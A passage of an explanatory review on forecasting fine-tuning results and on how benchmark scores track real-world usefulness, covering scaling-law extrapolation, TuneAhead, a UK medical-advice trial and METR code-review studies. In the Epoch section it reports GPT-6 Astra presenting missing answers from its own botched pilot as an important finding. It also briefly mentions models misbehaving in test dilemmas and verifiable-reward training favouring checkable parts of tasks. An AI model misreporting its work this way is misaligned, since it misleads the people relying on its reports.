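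In a small reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers avoided the problem of different recipes by training three base models on HealthBench for the same 200 steps, with rewards based on rubrics. RuDE had scored Qwen2.5 14B at 63.6, Qwen3 4B at 53.9 and Qwen2.5 7B at 40.7, and the models ranked in that order after training. Size can't explain why the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one. But Qwen3 is a newer generation, so many developers would have guessed the same order, and three models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

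### Extrapolating from small runs

RuDE involves no training, so it can't account for the data a developer plans to use. An older approach is to tune each candidate on a little of that data and extrapolate. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, worked out what curve the extrapolation should follow. They tuned 30 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on subsets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. The data covered instructions, English-to-Chinese translation and writing news headlines.

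In pre-training, loss usually follows a power law, which is close to a straight line when both the loss and the amount of data are on logarithmic scales. In fine-tuning, the curve often started out flatter and steepened before it straightened. Lin and colleagues' formula allows for this:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^\beta} + E$$

$D$ is the number of tuning examples, and $E$ is the loss the model would approach with unlimited data. $B$ and $\beta$ control the size and speed of the improvement. The new term, $D_l$, represents how much the model has already learned about the task from pre-training. While $D^\beta$ is small compared with $D_l$, extra examples make little difference.

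In an invented example with $\beta = 0.5$, model A has $B = 100$, $D_l = 100$ and $E = 1.5$, and model B has $B = 600$, $D_l = 300$ and $E = 1.0$.

| Tuning examples | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 2.33 | 2.88 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.59 | 1.46 |

The model that performs best after fine-tuning on a small sample can fall behind when more data is used. In one study, Cerebras-GPT-256M looked best of four models at around 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT-124M, about half its size, was better with all the data.

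The formula fitted the measured curves with an average error of 0.007 in the logarithm of the loss, compared with 0.036 for the older power law, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. But for choosing models, Lin and colleagues prefer a simpler procedure. They tune each model on the largest subset their budget allows, then on half of that, then a quarter, and draw a straight line through the results on logarithmic scales. When a new point falls far off the line, they assume it belongs to the early, flatter part of the curve and stop. They then extend the line to the full data set.

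This table shows the correlation between each method's ranking score and the models' results after full tuning, averaged over budgets from 1/512 to 1/8 of the data.

| Data | Extrapolation | Result on the largest subset | Score before tuning | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.63 | 0.34 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Headlines | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.49 | −0.24 |

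Extrapolation was best throughout, but its advantage was smaller for picking a single model. For translation, choosing the model that did best on the largest subset worked as well, on average, as choosing by extrapolation. For the other two data sets, extrapolation picked clearly better models. Extrapolation did worst with very little data, when every point may lie on the flat part of the curve. With 1/512 of the instruction data, the correlation was only 0.46.

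Lin and colleagues' comparison between models is flawed because it uses loss per token, and the 30 models use several different tokenizers. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, usually splits a Chinese character into several tokens, some of which are very easy to predict. The mix of tokenizers may be part of the reason larger models did not reliably do better. It doesn't affect how well the formula fits any one model's curve, and a developer could avoid the problem by comparing scores on the task itself.

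### Adding features of the data

A developer who has chosen a model still has to choose the data and the training settings. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the result of a particular combination from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the data set, including its size, the shares of near-duplicates and unusual examples, and how well a reference model predicts the text. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps and include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates, and how much it rises after a small change to the weights.

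The researchers ran more than 1,300 complete fine-tunings of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, using different data sets and settings, and recorded each tuned model's MMLU score. They fitted a set of decision trees to predict the score from the 24 measurements, then tested it on 370 runs not used in the fitting. The error in this table is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses.

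| Predictor | Error (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the loss curve of the trial run | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Pre-trained model's perplexity on the data | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| Speed at which the loss falls in the trial run | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM (results of smaller models) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead, data features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| TuneAhead, trial run only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
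| TuneAhead, both | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Combining the two kinds of measurement more than halved the error of either alone. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.99, but even the two weakest methods reached 0.90 and 0.92, because the tuned models' scores varied so widely (the published errors imply a standard deviation of about 15 points or more). Most developers choose between candidates whose scores are closer together. If the forecasts for their candidates had a standard deviation of two points and the error stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.81, and the candidate with the higher forecast would be the better of two about 80% of the time.

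More than half of the test runs ended below 50% on MMLU. In one example, the tuned model scored 20.2%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, so the tuning had broken a working model. TuneAhead is therefore largely predicting whether a run will do serious damage. This is useful, but easier than predicting which of several sensible runs will be best.

As a filter for runs that would score above 55%, the method selected 36% of the runs for full training, kept 94.5% of those that would have reached the target and saved 58% of the computing. When the target was 70%, which only 2.9% of the runs reached, it selected 8.8% of the runs. These included 84% of the runs that reached the target, but by these figures more than two thirds of the selected runs would have fallen short.

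TuneAhead also estimates how much each measurement contributed to a forecast. For the run that scored 20.2%, it pointed to an unstable loss and a data set in which 77% of the examples were near-duplicates. The researchers lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and removed duplicates and unusual examples, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made all these changes together, so the result doesn't show which diagnosis was right.

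The researchers also tested the same 1,300 tuned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The forecast error was 2.17 points, compared with 2.54 for ProxyLM. Forecasts were less accurate for other base models, with errors of 5.02 points for Llama 3 8B and 3.75 for Qwen2 0.5B. For each of these, the researchers had to fit a new predictor to 400 or 450 runs of that model. They suggest that the smaller number of runs may explain the larger errors, but the models may also be harder to predict.

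### How long a trial run should be

A hundred steps may be too few for some tasks and a waste of time for others. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, offer a way to think about this. Let $R$ be the final score and $I_c$ everything known after a trial of $c$ steps, including facts about the data. The expected squared error of the best possible forecast splits into two parts:

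$$\text{Risk}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \text{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)]}_{\text{shrinks with a longer trial}}$$

The uncertainty has two parts: a floor that would remain even after watching the whole run, and a second part that comes from having seen only the beginning. Under some assumptions about how training settles down, the second part can't shrink faster than a power law, $Kc^{-\alpha}$. If it follows that law with $\alpha = 1$, a trial ten times as long cuts it to a tenth of its original size. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same extension only cuts it to 63%.

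Tasks therefore fall into three kinds. For the film reviews of SST-2, uncertainty falls so quickly that a trial adds little to a forecast based on facts about the data. For the maths problems of GSM8K, uncertainty can fall to a low level but does so slowly, so a longer trial is worthwhile. When the data are very noisy or ambiguous, uncertainty remains high and no trial will help much. A developer should stop the trial once the expected reduction in error no longer justifies another step.

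To measure these patterns, the researchers used five models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks that also included MMLU, TruthfulQA and summarising conversations. They ran 1,500 repetitions for each task and trial length, changing only the random elements of training, and assigned each task to one of the three kinds. Trials of 25 steps gave the same assignment as the full analysis for 69% of tasks, and trials of 100 steps did so for 90%. Extending the trials to 200 steps did not increase agreement.

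These percentages measure whether a short trial identifies the kind of task, not how accurately it forecasts a score. The researchers compared forecasts from data features, trial runs and both, and found that trial runs helped mainly with tasks like GSM8K. They didn't report how their forecast errors compare with those of outside methods such as ProxyLM. They also smoothed the measurements so that uncertainty can't rise as the trial gets longer, which partly explains the steady decline in uncertainty they found.

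The floor is also hard to interpret. Once a run is complete, the final weights are known, so by the definition the only remaining uncertainty should come from randomness in the test itself. But the researchers also attribute the floor to noisy labels and a poor match between model and data, which would not by themselves make the final score uncertain at that point. Their practical suggestion doesn't depend on what causes the floor, and it points to a gap in the evidence for TuneAhead, whose main tests did not include multi-step reasoning tasks like GSM8K. If uncertainty falls slowly on such tasks, a 100-step trial may forecast them less well than it forecasts MMLU.

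### Costs and uses

| Method | Choice it helps with | Cost for each candidate | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuDE | base model | about 6 GPU-hours on average, no training | rubrics and pairs of answers for the field |
| Extrapolation from subsets | base model for particular data | at most twice the chosen fraction of a full run | nothing |
| TuneAhead | data and settings for one model | about 8 minutes for the trial run | hundreds of finished runs of that model |
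| Risk decomposition | length of the trial run | none once the task is analysed | many repeated runs of similar tasks |

The last column matters most for a small team. In the TuneAhead paper's example, a full run takes about three GPU-hours, so the 1,300 runs needed to train the predictor would take roughly 3,900 GPU-hours, even without repeats. If the predictor saves 58% of the compute per candidate, a team starting from nothing would have to screen about 2,200 more candidates to recover the compute used for training. A company that tunes the same model every day may already have the records. Zeng and colleagues' learned combination of perplexity and few-shot scores also needs completed runs to learn from.

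RuDE's existing pairs cover only four fields, and anyone working in another would have to write rubrics and pay for two strong models to produce and check the answers. That work makes more sense for a developer who compares new base models regularly than for someone choosing once. With only three or four candidates, it is probably simpler to tune each one on some of the real data, much as train-before-test does with a benchmark's training set. Also tuning them on repeatedly halved subsets and extrapolating from the results at most doubles the computing, and it can reveal a model that starts slowly but will end up ahead.

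## Test scores of tuned models and their performance in use

The forecasting methods above predict test scores, but a hospital wants sound advice and a software company wants code it can keep. Even a perfect forecast of a tuned model's score helps them only if higher-scoring models also do the job better.

Test scores might not predict performance in use for three main reasons. First, a test usually covers only part of the job. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI points out that most of them are simple. Someone who needs new features for a company's private code can't learn much from it. Second, the tuning may have resembled the test, which can raise the score more than the ability, as with models trained on multiple-choice questions. Third, a model in use works with people and tools that the test left out. A patient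 may forget to mention the symptom that matters, or may ignore a correct answer.

### Medical advice to real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public use the models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

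The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and listed the medical conditions behind that choice. Each group provided 600 answers.

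The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without any people involved. This table gives percentages of cases:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

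Some of the loss came from users leaving out important information. They did so in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

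The rest of the loss came after the model answered. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but users put one in their final answer at most about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

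People without a model were better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a model, which means they succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

Two common substitutes for testing with real users did not predict these results. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The second was a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their accuracy on a scenario was unrelated to that of real users.

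For the course of action, the relationship was weak. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored roughly 6 to 10 points higher. This may understate the relationship, because the simulated patients usually got a scenario right in all ten runs or in none, which spreads their scores much further apart than real users' scores.

These comparisons test whether a benchmark shows where a given model will fail its users. The study included only three models, so it provides little evidence on whether a better-scoring model helps people more. Command R+ ranked last both when tested alone and in the number of relevant conditions its users listed. GPT-4o and Llama 3 switched ranks between the two measures, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

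The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The trial took place in 2024, so its models are old. But they already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add very little on that measure. Newer models would have to improve by asking better questions and giving advice that is easier to follow. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring that improvement.

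### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can check whether code works, but a software project also needs code that other people can read and maintain. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts.

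METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not use any of them as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The staff estimated that fixing one would take a person about 26 minutes, a third of the average time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

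*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a small study by METR, which recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

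On average, the models' patches passed the automatic tests for 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have accepted patches for about 21%. Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, and these four accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rate by 0.68, which narrows the gap from 35 points to 24. About half of the patches that passed the tests would still have failed review.

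The adjustment could be too small, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which their own projects had already accepted. If that raised the 68%, the models should be compared with a lower figure, and they did somewhat better than the adjusted rate suggests. METR also stresses that the models had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might fix many of the problems.

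The results for individual models show what the test score missed:

| Model | Issues where the patch passed the tests (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 |

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 scored between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on the tests, but its code quality was much worse than the Claude models'.

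One possible cause of the gap is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It rewards a model for what a program can check, so METR suggests that models may get better at those parts of a task than at the rest. If so, the gap should grow as developers do more of this training. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is unclear from these data whether the gap is growing.

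### Whole tasks at a research organisation

The newest models in METR's comparison are more than a year old. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested much newer ones on work that Epoch AI does regularly. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

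Epoch AI graded the work against the standards it sets for employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues regard this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

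A model can meet most of the requirements of its tasks and still produce almost no usable work. If a task has ten requirements and failures are independent, a model that meets each requirement 65% of the time has a 1.3% chance of meeting all ten. That chance rises to 35% at 90% and 60% at 95%. Real failures tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a model could improve steadily on the requirements for a long time before anyone could use its work without checking it, and then become useful quite quickly.

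Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI has already removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing tasks that models can do makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the next generation of models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard either. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

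### Good behaviour on a test and elsewhere

A test of behaviour can mislead in the same way, especially when the training data resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score, but the models did no better in separate audits.

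Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked much better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model itself had to act in the test, rather than advise someone else on what to do. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

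Two tuned models could therefore score equally well on the fictional dilemmas and behave very differently elsewhere. Perhaps a model that practises giving reasons learns something that applies widely, whereas one that sees the right choice in many similar scenes mostly learns to recognise the scene. Even if that explanation is wrong, the score is a weaker guide to behaviour elsewhere when the tuning data resembles the test, and a developer who didn't compare the data with the test might never notice the resemblance.

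Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities and isn't based on a measured rate. It is compatible with the success of the advice training, which shows that good behaviour can carry over but not that it usually does. Narrow training on insecure code, by contrast, sometimes made models behave badly in general, so it isn't safe to assume that the effects of bad training will stay contained.

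### Where scores do track useful work

Benchmark scores can still help people choose between models, particularly when the models are far apart. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks that the leading closed models did fairly well. Open-weight models also trail on benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, for example.

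METR's results fit this too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on the fewest issues by a wide margin, and maintainers would accept many more patches from the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Test scores predicted acceptance poorly only among the later models, whose scores were close together, much like those of base models of the same size.

It also helps to use benchmarks from the field where the model will be used. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke Epoch's index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields but did badly at software engineering. A software company that chose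 by overall score could have picked the wrong model both times.

Evidence from completed work suggests that AI tools have become more useful as scores have risen. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes accepted into the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those times are estimates by three AI models and may be wrong. The analysis also doesn't compare one model with another, so better tools and more practised users could explain some of the growth.

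High scores don't guarantee a benefit, though. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the Codex data are more recent and suggest that benchmark gains have since come with some improvement in real work.

### A check before deployment

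A developer who has tuned a model for a particular job can test it on that job directly. The test requests should come from real use, including incomplete and badly worded ones, and the developer should keep them and anything similar out of the tuning data. Some should deliberately differ from the tuning data, because the advice training and the direct training in *Teaching Claude Why* gave different results only in tests of that kind.

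The test should use the whole system, with the same instructions, documents and tools that it will have in use. Ha and colleagues found in *MedMeta* that adding abstracts to the prompt helped more than medical training did, so a test without the documents might favour the wrong model. If members of the public will use the system, they should take part in the test, and some of them should do the task as they do it now. A comparison group of this kind allowed Bean and colleagues to find that people did worse at naming conditions with a model than without one. They suggest starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only if those go well.

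Graders need to know the subject, because crowd workers have rated imitation models highly for confident answers that were wrong. They should not know which answers came from the model, and some human work should be mixed in to show how strict or inconsistent they are, as in METR's study. Asking whether they would accept the work and how long it would take to fix is more useful than asking for a mark out of ten. To see what the tuning has damaged, the developer should also compare the tuned and untuned models on the same requests, including some from outside the job and some that the model should refuse.

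The number of requests limits how precisely such a check can compare two models. If two models each get 100 different requests and graders accept about 60% of the answers, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 points. Giving both models the same requests usually reduces this margin.

Detecting rare but serious mistakes takes far more test cases. If a model makes such a mistake on 3% of requests, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent requests is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. A clean result on 100 requests is therefore still consistent with a serious mistake rate of almost 3%. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 requests with no serious mistakes. Few teams can have experts grade that many answers before launch, so they also need to keep checking samples of real answers afterwards.
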